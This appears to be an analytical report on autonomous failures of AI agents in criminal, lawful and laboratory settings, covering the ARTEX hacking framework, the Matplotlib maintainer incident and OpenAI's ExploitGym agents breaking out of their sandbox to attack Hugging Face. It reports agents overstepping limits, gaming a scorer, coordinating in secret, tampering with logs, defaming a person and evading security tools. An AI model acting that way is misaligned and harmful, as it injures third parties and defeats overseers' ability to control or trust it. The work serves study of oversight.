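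*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google, which rents out cloud computing as well as models, disrupted several campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets. Documented cases of other hosts doing this to criminals' agents are hard to find. The median ARTEX console stayed reachable for only eight days, possibly because hosts were shutting them down. Operators finishing jobs, changing servers or adding firewalls could also explain the figure.

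### The victim's three hours

ARTEX attacks are noisy enough that victims have a good chance of noticing something, but so fast that they have a poor chance of acting on it in time. According to the FBI's notice of 13 November 2026, agents sent more than 500 requests while guessing at web directories and listed over 110,000 objects, such as user accounts and computers, from Windows network directories. But when a break-in takes less than three hours, there may be nobody at work to respond to a 2 a.m. alert until it is too late.

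Security software can react faster. The FBI reports that such software blocked agents' attempts to reach the servers that control a network's accounts. No person acted at the time, so this doesn't count as correction. The agents responded by listing the Windows machines that lacked one well-known security product.

When defenders block one route, the agent often finds another. The Hacker News cites an analysis of 184 ARTEX builds in which agents replaced blocked internet addresses within minutes. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracked had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. A victim that shuts the agent out completely protects only itself, not the other organisations on the list.

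### What the police add

Police usually learn of an attack after it has happened, but they can compare reports from many victims, force companies to hand over records, and arrest people. The FBI dates criminal use of ARTEX to at least August 2026, about three months before its notice. The notice gives defenders technical signs to look for and advice on protecting themselves. It reports no arrests or seized servers, though the FBI may have investigations it isn't discussing.

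An arrest doesn't necessarily stop an unattended agent, so the police would also have to find the server, or persuade the host or the model's provider to cut the agent off.

Outsiders regularly correct criminals' agents, as the 832 bans show, but they rarely seem to do so during a fast attack, when an attentive operator could still have stopped a mistake.

### When the model has no provider

A criminal can remove the best-informed outsider by running an open-weight model privately. The effect depends on whose computer it runs on:

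| Outsider | Rented model | Open-weight model on the criminal's own computer | Open-weight model on a stolen computer or cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Can read the instructions and close the account | Sees nothing | Sees nothing |
| Host | Can close a rented attack server | Has nothing to close if the framework is there too | Can notice unusual use and close the account |
| Victim | Sees the attack on its own network | Sees the same | Sees the same, while the computer's owner may notice the extra use |
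| Police | Can demand records from the provider and the host | Must find and seize the computer | May get the computer and its records from the owner |

Stealing the computing power is cheaper but riskier in one respect, because a large request for more of it can draw the attention of both the host and the account's owner, who will also receive the bill. Mitchell describes an intruder who got into a victim's cloud account, turned on its AI services, set up computers there and then asked for a higher limit on graphics processors.

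Criminals who choose open-weight models don't necessarily run them themselves, partly because the best ones need expensive hardware. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) reports on an attacker whose ARTEX installation used a DeepSeek model, which CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably accessed through a reseller. The attacker also ran sessions on GLM and Grok, which come from two other companies. Each provider would have seen only part of the campaign, and the reseller may have hidden the customer's identity from DeepSeek, but outsiders would see even less of a model running on the attacker's own hardware.

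### The spread of ARTEX after its withdrawal

The developer of an agent framework might also want to stop criminals from using it, and ARTEX is a test of what a developer can do. On 8 October 2026, its creator, who uses the name Autumn-27, withdrew the code from the code-sharing site GitHub. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) reports the creator's statement that criminal use ran counter to the tool's purpose and that future development would be closed. Cox also spoke to several people who were still distributing the tool for anyone to download.

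The Hacker News reports that the security company Intezer found 8,427 ARTEX consoles visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the withdrawal. An English translation went up on GitHub the same day the original came down. By 24 November it had nearly 18,500 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks, compared with an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 for the original in its first ten weeks.

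The count is by internet address, so a console that moves to a new server counts twice. The median life is eight days, so this could inflate the total a lot. But about 4,200 consoles were online in the final week alone, five times the 831 that had appeared in all the months before the withdrawal, and a week is too short for much double counting.

The other problem with the count is that many of the consoles belong to researchers and to teams that test their own organisations' defences. Both groups had more reason to install ARTEX once it was in the news. If criminals ran only a tenth of the consoles online in the final week, they ran about 420.

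The withdrawal failed to stop the spread. Whether it made things worse is less clear, because ARTEX was already growing quickly. Fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August, so most of the 831 must have appeared in September and early October, at roughly 140 a week. After the withdrawal, the rate was between 900 and 1,300 a week. Publicity about the attacks could explain much of that increase, and nobody knows how many consoles there would have been if the code had stayed up.

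The developer had no way to reach copies that were already running, so the withdrawal did not correct any agent. Something similar seems to be happening with CyberStrikeAI, another AI hacking tool. Its maker, ThreatBook, discontinued the open-source version after attackers abused it, but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

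Model providers, however, can still cut off most of the ARTEX installations that researchers have examined, because those installations depend on models the providers host.

### A hospital loses its backups

Besides stopping an agent, outsiders have to work out what went wrong. People may not notice the damage from an autonomous failure, or may notice it without recognising that the agent chose to cause it.

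Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital as part of an extortion attack, encrypts the patient records and deletes the backups. There are at least four explanations:

- **The operator ordered it.** The instructions told the agent to delete any backups, so that the hospital would have to pay.
- **The operator expected it.** Nobody typed the order, but the operator knew that agents given this goal tend to delete backups, and was content with that.
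- **The agent made an error.** It was supposed to encrypt the backups and keep the key, or it took them for temporary files of its own.
- **The agent overreached.** The operator had told it to leave the backups alone, perhaps for fear of the police attention that a patient's death would bring, and it deleted them anyway to put more pressure on the hospital.

The first two cases are misuse and the last two are autonomous failures, but the hospital's logs could be identical in all four. They would show an administrator's account signing in and running a command, and the backups disappearing. ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so no part of it would be on the hospital's machines.

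Investigators would reasonably assume the deletion was deliberate, since extortionists have an obvious motive for it. If 95 of 100 such deletions were misuse, an investigator who always made that assumption would be right 95 times and miss all five autonomous failures.

A real attack comes close to this example. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and carried out from start to finish with no human directing it (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). The attack also lost the data it had encrypted, according to Cawley (2026) in *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'*. From the attacker's point of view, this was a failure only if the attacker meant to return the files.

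### The records that would tell them apart

To find out what happened at the hospital, investigators would need records from the attacker's side:

| Record | What it could show | Who may have it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions, including saved notes and lists of targets | Whether the operator ordered or forbade the deletion | The operator, and the model's provider or a reseller |
| The agent's log | What the agent was trying to do when it deleted the backups | The same |
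| The operator's reaction | Whether the deletion came as a surprise | The operator and any partners, the provider if the operator wrote to the agent, and the hospital if it came up in negotiations |
| Logs of earlier attacks | Whether the agent had done this before and the operator knew | The operator, and possibly several providers |

Deleting the backups was misuse if the instructions explicitly ordered it, and was probably error or overreach if they explicitly banned it. The agent's log may show which of those two it was. For example, if the agent wrote that it was clearing its own temporary files, that suggests an error. A model's written explanation can be incomplete or wrong, so the commands around it matter too.

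Intent is hardest to judge when the instructions are short and don't mention backups. An operator who expected the agent to delete them and one who never thought about it would have typed the same words. The best evidence is probably what the operator did next. Someone who learned of the deletion and then sent the agent to another hospital with the same instructions had accepted it by then, whatever they thought the first time.

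An operator who never reads the log never reacts to it, so the neglect that is supposed to make autonomous failures more likely also removes the operator's reaction, one of the records that would identify such failures.

Even a provider with access to an attacker's sessions may have to guess at the attacker's motives. Anthropic found that the hacktivist had tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would reinfect the system, and writes that this was "presumably" to keep access. That motive is likely, but the word "presumably" suggests that Anthropic found no explicit statement of it in the records.

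The South Korean bank attacks show how much difference the attacker's records can make. The FBI calls ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions financially motivated, as the targets suggest. CrowdStrike found the attacker's session histories and Claude's stored notes in directories left open to the internet. According to Bot Mutiny, these records show that the attacker had no specific plan to make money. The two accounts probably concern the same attacks, and they don't strictly conflict, since an attacker can want money without knowing how to get it. Some of the attacks also caused system outages, but the banks couldn't tell from the outages alone whether the attacker intended them.

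### How much stays hidden

Whether outsiders learn that a criminal's AI agent has failed depends mainly on whom the failure hurts. If it hurts only the operator, outsiders normally don't hear about it. The false reports of stolen cryptocurrency are public only because an ARTEX user left a database open. If the failure hurts a victim, outsiders are likely to learn of the damage, but they will usually attribute it to the criminal's intentions.

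The outsiders with the best records have little reason to correct this. Anthropic can ban an account for attacking a hospital without working out whether the agent exceeded its orders. It publishes a selection of its most notable cases, so readers can't use its reports to estimate how often agents fail. Prosecutors have a better reason to look, because intent can affect the sentence. But they need a defendant first, and a trial could come years after the attack.

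Most of the detailed records come from careless criminals. All four groups in CrowdStrike's study had left their servers open, as had the attacker of the South Korean banks and the owners of the ten ARTEX databases. Their agents may go wrong more often than other criminals' agents. There are surely more cases than the known ones, but nobody can say how many more.

Outsiders therefore probably miss most autonomous failures in criminal settings, and they are more likely to see the damage than its cause. The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that criminals' agents rarely fail. It isn't evidence that they often fail either, because the missing records could just as well show agents following instructions.

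## Lawful users who leave agents unattended

Premise 4 is that criminals' agents receive less correction than anyone else's, and were the first to receive so little. Testing this requires knowing how lawful users behave. They are much easier to study than criminals, because model companies can measure what their customers do and researchers can ask people.

### How many people approve everything in advance

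Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most detailed measurements. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved every action in advance in roughly 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Claude Code asked before each action by default at the time, so part of the rise may reflect users changing a setting they disliked.

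Anthropic later reported that by August, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

That month Anthropic changed the default on most of its plans. In new sessions, a second model now checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The user is notified only if the agent asks for permission or is blocked repeatedly. In Anthropic's study, most paid testers approved a dangerous command, while this checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Willison (2026) agrees that the checker is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11% would still get through. Anthropic reports that an earlier version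 missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

Only a human act counts as correction. Measured by approvals alone, someone using Claude Code on its default settings now does little more to correct the agent than a criminal running ARTEX does.

Developers whose agents still ask for approval often don't review the requests closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or using the internet, without close review. People who gave their agents more freedom did not use more safeguards to compensate. Those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't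 (70% against 43%). These figures are self-reported, and the real ones could be worse.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

### Why fewer approvals can go with more interruptions

In Anthropic's February data, users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from a user's message until the agent stops working.

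Suppose an agent is about to delete the wrong folder. A new user who reviews every step declines the command, which counts as a rejected request. An experienced user who has approved everything in advance watches the agent and presses stop, which counts as an interruption. Both users corrected the same mistake, but a count of approvals reflects only the first correction.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but the figures are averages for users with a given amount of experience, so they don't show that people interrupt the same sessions in which they approved everything. Someone could watch one agent closely in the afternoon and let another run unwatched overnight. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Interruptions don't always correct mistakes, either. The most common reason for interrupting was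 to supply missing context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside the AI companies, using almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to have their work on public projects logged. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back afterwards in another 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something didn't work. Most correction therefore came after the agent had acted. That works well for code, which a developer can change before anyone uses it, but not for an email that has already been sent.

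### How long agents run

Most turns are far too short to count as leaving an agent alone. The median in Claude Code was about 45 seconds. The longest turn in a thousand nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling back somewhat. Baumann and colleagues put the longest turn in a thousand at almost an hour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each message from a user set off about 10 actions on average, and that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

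Much longer runs happen inside AI companies. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. On one day in June, the median OpenAI employee who used it had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Nobody can read that much output as it is produced. But OpenAI's staff face no usage limits, and nearly two-thirds of individual users outside the company never ran two agents at once during the week studied.

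All of these figures leave out agents that people start from a script with nobody in the conversation, which is the most unattended lawful use. Johnston and colleagues exclude such runs from their measure of running time, although Anthropic calls them a substantial share of activity.

The best indication of its size comes from Anthropic's February study, which also sampled about a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because its classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none, but was nearly always right when it detected nobody. At least a quarter of the actions therefore showed no sign of a human, although some customers may have reviewed the results later, where Anthropic could not observe it.

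### Personal agents with wide permissions

Hobbyists give agents more access than most companies do. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is a free AI agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), it needs the user's files, passwords for online services, and keys to a paid AI model to be useful. It can run commands, send email and install new abilities for itself.

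In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw. They classified less than 3% of the posts as mainly about human oversight and 13% as mainly about what a run used and cost. Some users kept giving the agent more access, and one was working on getting it a phone number and a debit card. Another user discovered that the agent had been waking up every half hour to check whether it had anything to do, and complained about the price of the model it used each time.

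Reddit posts are a poor guide to how closely people watch their agents, because people rarely post about uneventful supervision. The posts are better evidence of the permissions they grant, and so are counts of exposed machines. OpenClaw's designers meant it to run privately at home, but observers reported about 500,000 instances reachable from the internet in late March 2026, according to *ASTELD* (2026). More than 15,000 of these had known flaws that would let a stranger run commands on them.

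### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, recognised that it came from an AI agent and closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, as Willison described at the time.

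*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes a routine rejection. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and Shambaugh had prepared this task for beginners to learn on. The agent had researched him and written a post of about 1,100 words that included false claims. Roughly a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post.

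At first nobody could find out who ran the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described it as a "social experiment". The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a copy of Shambaugh's last post on the case, includes excerpts from the operator's statement and the full text of the file that defined the agent's personality.

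The operator had told the agent, which ran on OpenClaw, to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. The operator also told it to set its own reminders to check messages and find new projects. The operator sometimes asked what code it had fixed. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". ARTEX operators supervised their agents in much the same way.

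OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file that both the operator and the agent can edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. The only prohibitions were against being an asshole and leaking private information. The operator did not know when the line about not backing down was added, so the agent may have written it.

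The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. Taken literally, one sentence of the operator's statement means that they *did* tell the agent how to respond, but the surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted by itself, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it. The operator has good reason to play down their part, but other evidence also suggests that the agent did the work. The code, the attack and a later apology appeared within a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, and the research and writing came too fast for a person to have done them by hand.

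If the denial is true, this was an autonomous failure. It was probably overreach, because the agent broke one of its only two rules, but this is uncertain because it also followed several other lines of the same file fairly well.

The operator did little about the harm. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional", and kept it running for six days after the attack appeared. The attack stayed online even after the agent apologised. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and activity on the agent's GitHub account then stopped.

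The operator had taken more care over their own safety. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. It also switched between models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything it did. In terms of the checking rule, the operator had reduced their own possible loss to almost nothing without reducing other people's, as a careful criminal would also do.

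### Unattended agents inside companies

Companies have more to lose than criminals, yet some still let agents work alone for hours. Anthropic reports that Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished code in the morning. Vorwerck (2026) explains in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Both accounts promote Anthropic's product, but criminals face the same bottleneck.

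Anthropic's incident log includes cases in which its own engineers' agents overreached. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are copies of a project's code kept on a server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. In a long-running session, an agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of programs and delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors, but the automatic checker stopped it. These users were experts whose employer knew who they were, so accountability doesn't prevent overreach, though it probably gets the damage repaired sooner.

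Lawful users can also prepare for mistakes they won't be there to see. Anthropic advises people who leave an agent running on a research computer to have it save its work after every meaningful step, so they can go back if something goes wrong. A criminal can keep a similar history of the agent's code, but that won't restore access to a network once the victim has noticed the break-in.

### Lawful and criminal supervision compared

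| | Lawful users | Criminals |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissions** | From read-only access to a hobbyist's email, passwords and bank card | Usually wide, because breaking in requires it |
| **Approval** | Often given in advance, and now left to an automatic checker by default in Claude Code | From four to six decisions per intrusion in the 2025 espionage campaign to none in the ARTEX cryptocurrency campaign |
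| **Review** | Frequent for code, though only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed log or audit actions | Mostly questions about results, with careful retesting by a few |
| **Ability to stop** | The operator can stop the agent, and outsiders can usually find somebody to ask | The operator can stop the agent, but outsiders must block it, cut off its model or find its server |
| **Accountability** | To employers, customers and courts, unless the operator is anonymous | Only if somebody identifies them |

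Lawful users and criminals differ least in approval and most in accountability. Review falls somewhere between, because a developer normally wants to use the code and has to find out whether it works, while a thief who needs only one success in 292 attempts can ignore the failures.

The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun has no apparent criminal purpose but fits the criminal column on nearly every row. Being identifiable may therefore matter more than being law-abiding. The checking rule supports this, because even a small chance of having to pay for harm to others can make checking worthwhile.

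### Whether lawful users step in once harm appears

A defender of premise 4 could reply that lawful users may be careless beforehand but will correct an agent once it does harm, whereas a criminal may not care. The evidence for this is strongest when the harm falls on the users themselves. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task, while 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. But a criminal also has a reason to correct an agent that fails at its task, so this doesn't distinguish the two groups much.

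Lawful and criminal operators should differ more when strangers bear the harm. If a company's agent takes down a service, its customers will complain, and the company has contracts and a reputation to protect. When ARTEX agents overwrote a distributor's app files, the distributor restored the files, and there is no sign that the operator, who stood to gain from the change, did anything about it.

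The Matplotlib case shows the limits of the reply. The operator learned of the harm, sent a mild rebuke and carried on. But they eventually read what Shambaugh had written and came forward, so he had someone to ask. Victims of theft can't count on that. One case can't show how lawful hobbyists usually behave, and those who promptly switched off a misbehaving agent would never have made the news.

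### Who came first, and who corrects least

On the public record, lawful users left agents unattended before criminals did. In Anthropic's sample, they were running agents at a large scale with no visible human involvement by early 2026, and MJ Rathbun was running largely unattended by February. In the best-documented criminal operation of that period, the espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, people still made decisions in every intrusion. The first ransomware attack that investigators described as having no human direction came in July 2026, and the known ARTEX campaigns came later. Some criminals may have left agents unattended earlier without being noticed, but to have been first, they would have had to do so before a very large number of programmers did.

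Criminals probably correct their agents least. In the ARTEX cryptocurrency campaign, even if each of the 292 objectives counts as a separate instruction, the operator gave one for about every 1,400 messages. An ordinary Claude Code user gives one for about every 10 actions. Messages and actions are different units, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. The comparison is still unfair because it compares an extreme criminal case with typical interactive use. A company's overnight script might be much closer to ARTEX, but no one has published the figures.

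Even if criminals rarely correct their agents, they don't necessarily have the most uncorrected agents. About 4,200 ARTEX consoles were online in the last week of the November count, many of them run by researchers. If the owners of 1% of the 500,000 exposed OpenClaw instances had stopped paying attention, that would leave 5,000 agents unattended, and lawful users leave other products running too.

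## Where autonomous failures appeared first

The largest autonomous failure on public record happened at OpenAI. In July 2026, during a test of how well its models could hack, hundreds of the company's agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, whose site hosts AI models and datasets. Premise 5 is that autonomous failures appear first where correction is weakest, so if criminals correct their agents least, the earliest failures should be theirs rather than an AI company's.

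### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without internet access. It had switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products to measure the most the models could do.

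Three outside researchers later studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, and about 700 went on to join the attack. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

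On 8 July an agent with an impossible task asked for help on the board. Within hours, agents there had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and on 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI reports that they went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

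OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents were trying to fool a check that did not exist. They could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

The agents clearly overstepped their instructions, which limited each agent to the flaw named in its task. METR found reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

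### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 are 22% of the test but were 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards in training for bypassing the intended route. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it got into where OpenAI kept the program, copied it and received a reward. Such rewards make a model more likely to try similar things again, and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one training run.

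An experiment described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports this explanation. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Criminals who rent or download a model also get the effects of its training, and stripping out its refusals would probably leave any tendency to cheat in place.

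OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, whereas METR concludes that they were mainly looking for information about the scorer. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have prevented the attack.

### The missed warnings

People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | Agents were still reaching outside addresses in June |
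| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the package store | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged odd account activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

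The response on 5 July was a correction because it cut off the agents' access, but the staff treated the problem as a server flaw. They repaired the server, OpenAI restarted its tests, and agents reached the internet again within about a day. The leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board, although responders had seen it on 27 June.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn its agents had breached another company until a week later. OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the alert on 27 June also reached people who could have stopped the run, and they let it continue. Faster alerts help only if the people who receive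 them recognise the problem.

### An attacker nobody could identify

The attack looked like a crime for several days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and suggested that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight model, but both guesses were wrong. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as one of the first cyberattacks driven by an AI agent.

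OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing records. Credentials that OpenAI had found among its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and far more AI expertise than most victims, but it couldn't tell from its own side that nobody had ordered the attack. It first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the attack commands as dangerous, so it had to use an open-weight model. If the agents had belonged to somebody who kept no records, police and the public would probably still think that criminals had sent them.

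### What the investigators could not check

The outside researchers had six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. Their review did not cover the message boards from May or the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. They also could not query the research model.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes, and METR cannot rule out that they sometimes misled the researchers. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had tampered with the record so that it showed a different command from the one that had run. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but a careful forgery would be much harder to spot.

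The message count comes from a copy of the board and is probably accurate, but accounts of what individual agents were trying to do are less certain. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the company gave the agents, which would be the best evidence of what it had forbidden.

### Other tests that reached real people

A similar failure followed when the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which the institute had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations.

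In the worst of the ten runs that went out of bounds, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The behaviour began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave strangers alone, and AISI is unsure how far they treated the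 people as real, so these cases are less certain examples of overreach than OpenAI's.

OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, so Anthropic had missed them for about three months. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them either.

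Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact the connection was open, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that had built the test environment. Attacking a stranger's server under that impression is closer to error than to overreach. But the models differed in what they did when evidence emerged that the targets were real:

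- An internal research model stopped its attack.
- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and continued.
- Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the simulation and published it. Fifteen real systems installed it.

noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a fourth incident, which this search had missed, surfaced in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

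Irregular had itself warned about this kind of behaviour in March. Its *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes experiments in which agents running on public models did routine office work in a simulated company. Nobody asked them to break through any security. When one agent couldn't open a restricted document, the agent directing it demanded that it find a way, and it forged an administrator's login. Another agent tried to switch off a server's security software because the software had blocked a download, and succeeded in one run.

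These experiments are weak evidence of how often agents turn to hacking. Irregular used pushy prompts, such as telling the lead agent not to take no for an answer, and the agent on the server was more likely to refuse than to persist. But they do show that agents can turn to hacking without somebody switching off the filters and setting them a hacking task.

### Poor governance or a rogue AI

Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* argues that the more worrying part of the incident was how poorly OpenAI monitored its agents and prepared to stop them. Removing the filters may have been necessary for the test, but OpenAI should then have relied more on other controls, such as strict network isolation and automatic shutdown. The missed warnings support this view.

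Experts also disagree about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, rejected it in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) because he thought the agent did what OpenAI had asked, though it cheated to do so. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task. METR's findings, published a month after both spoke, support Hobbhahn's view because the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

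Poor governance helps explain why nobody stopped the agents, but it is a weaker explanation for why they needed to be stopped. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that the field had run tests like this for years. If the way tests were run stayed much the same and the outcome changed, the models probably account for part of the difference.

In July, Anthropic called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. At the end of August, after AISI's case, it blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models. They had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Neither fault requires an agent to have malicious aims of its own.

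### What the tests shared with crime

The tests resembled criminal operations in several ways that should make failures more likely:

| Condition | Laboratory tests | Criminal operations |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Reduced, because testers switched off the filters against hacking | Reduced, because criminals choose permissive models or get round the safeguards |
| Number of runs | From 122 at AISI to tens of thousands at OpenAI | Unknown, but probably large |
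| Goals | Hard, and sometimes impossible | Hard, but often with other targets to try |
| Monitoring during the run | Mostly general security alerts | Mostly occasional questions about results |
| Models | Some stronger than anything criminals could get | Public models, often cheaper and weaker |
| Limits on the task | Explicit at OpenAI, mostly implied elsewhere | Few or none |
| After a failure | Testers search their records and publish what they find | Outsiders rarely see the records |

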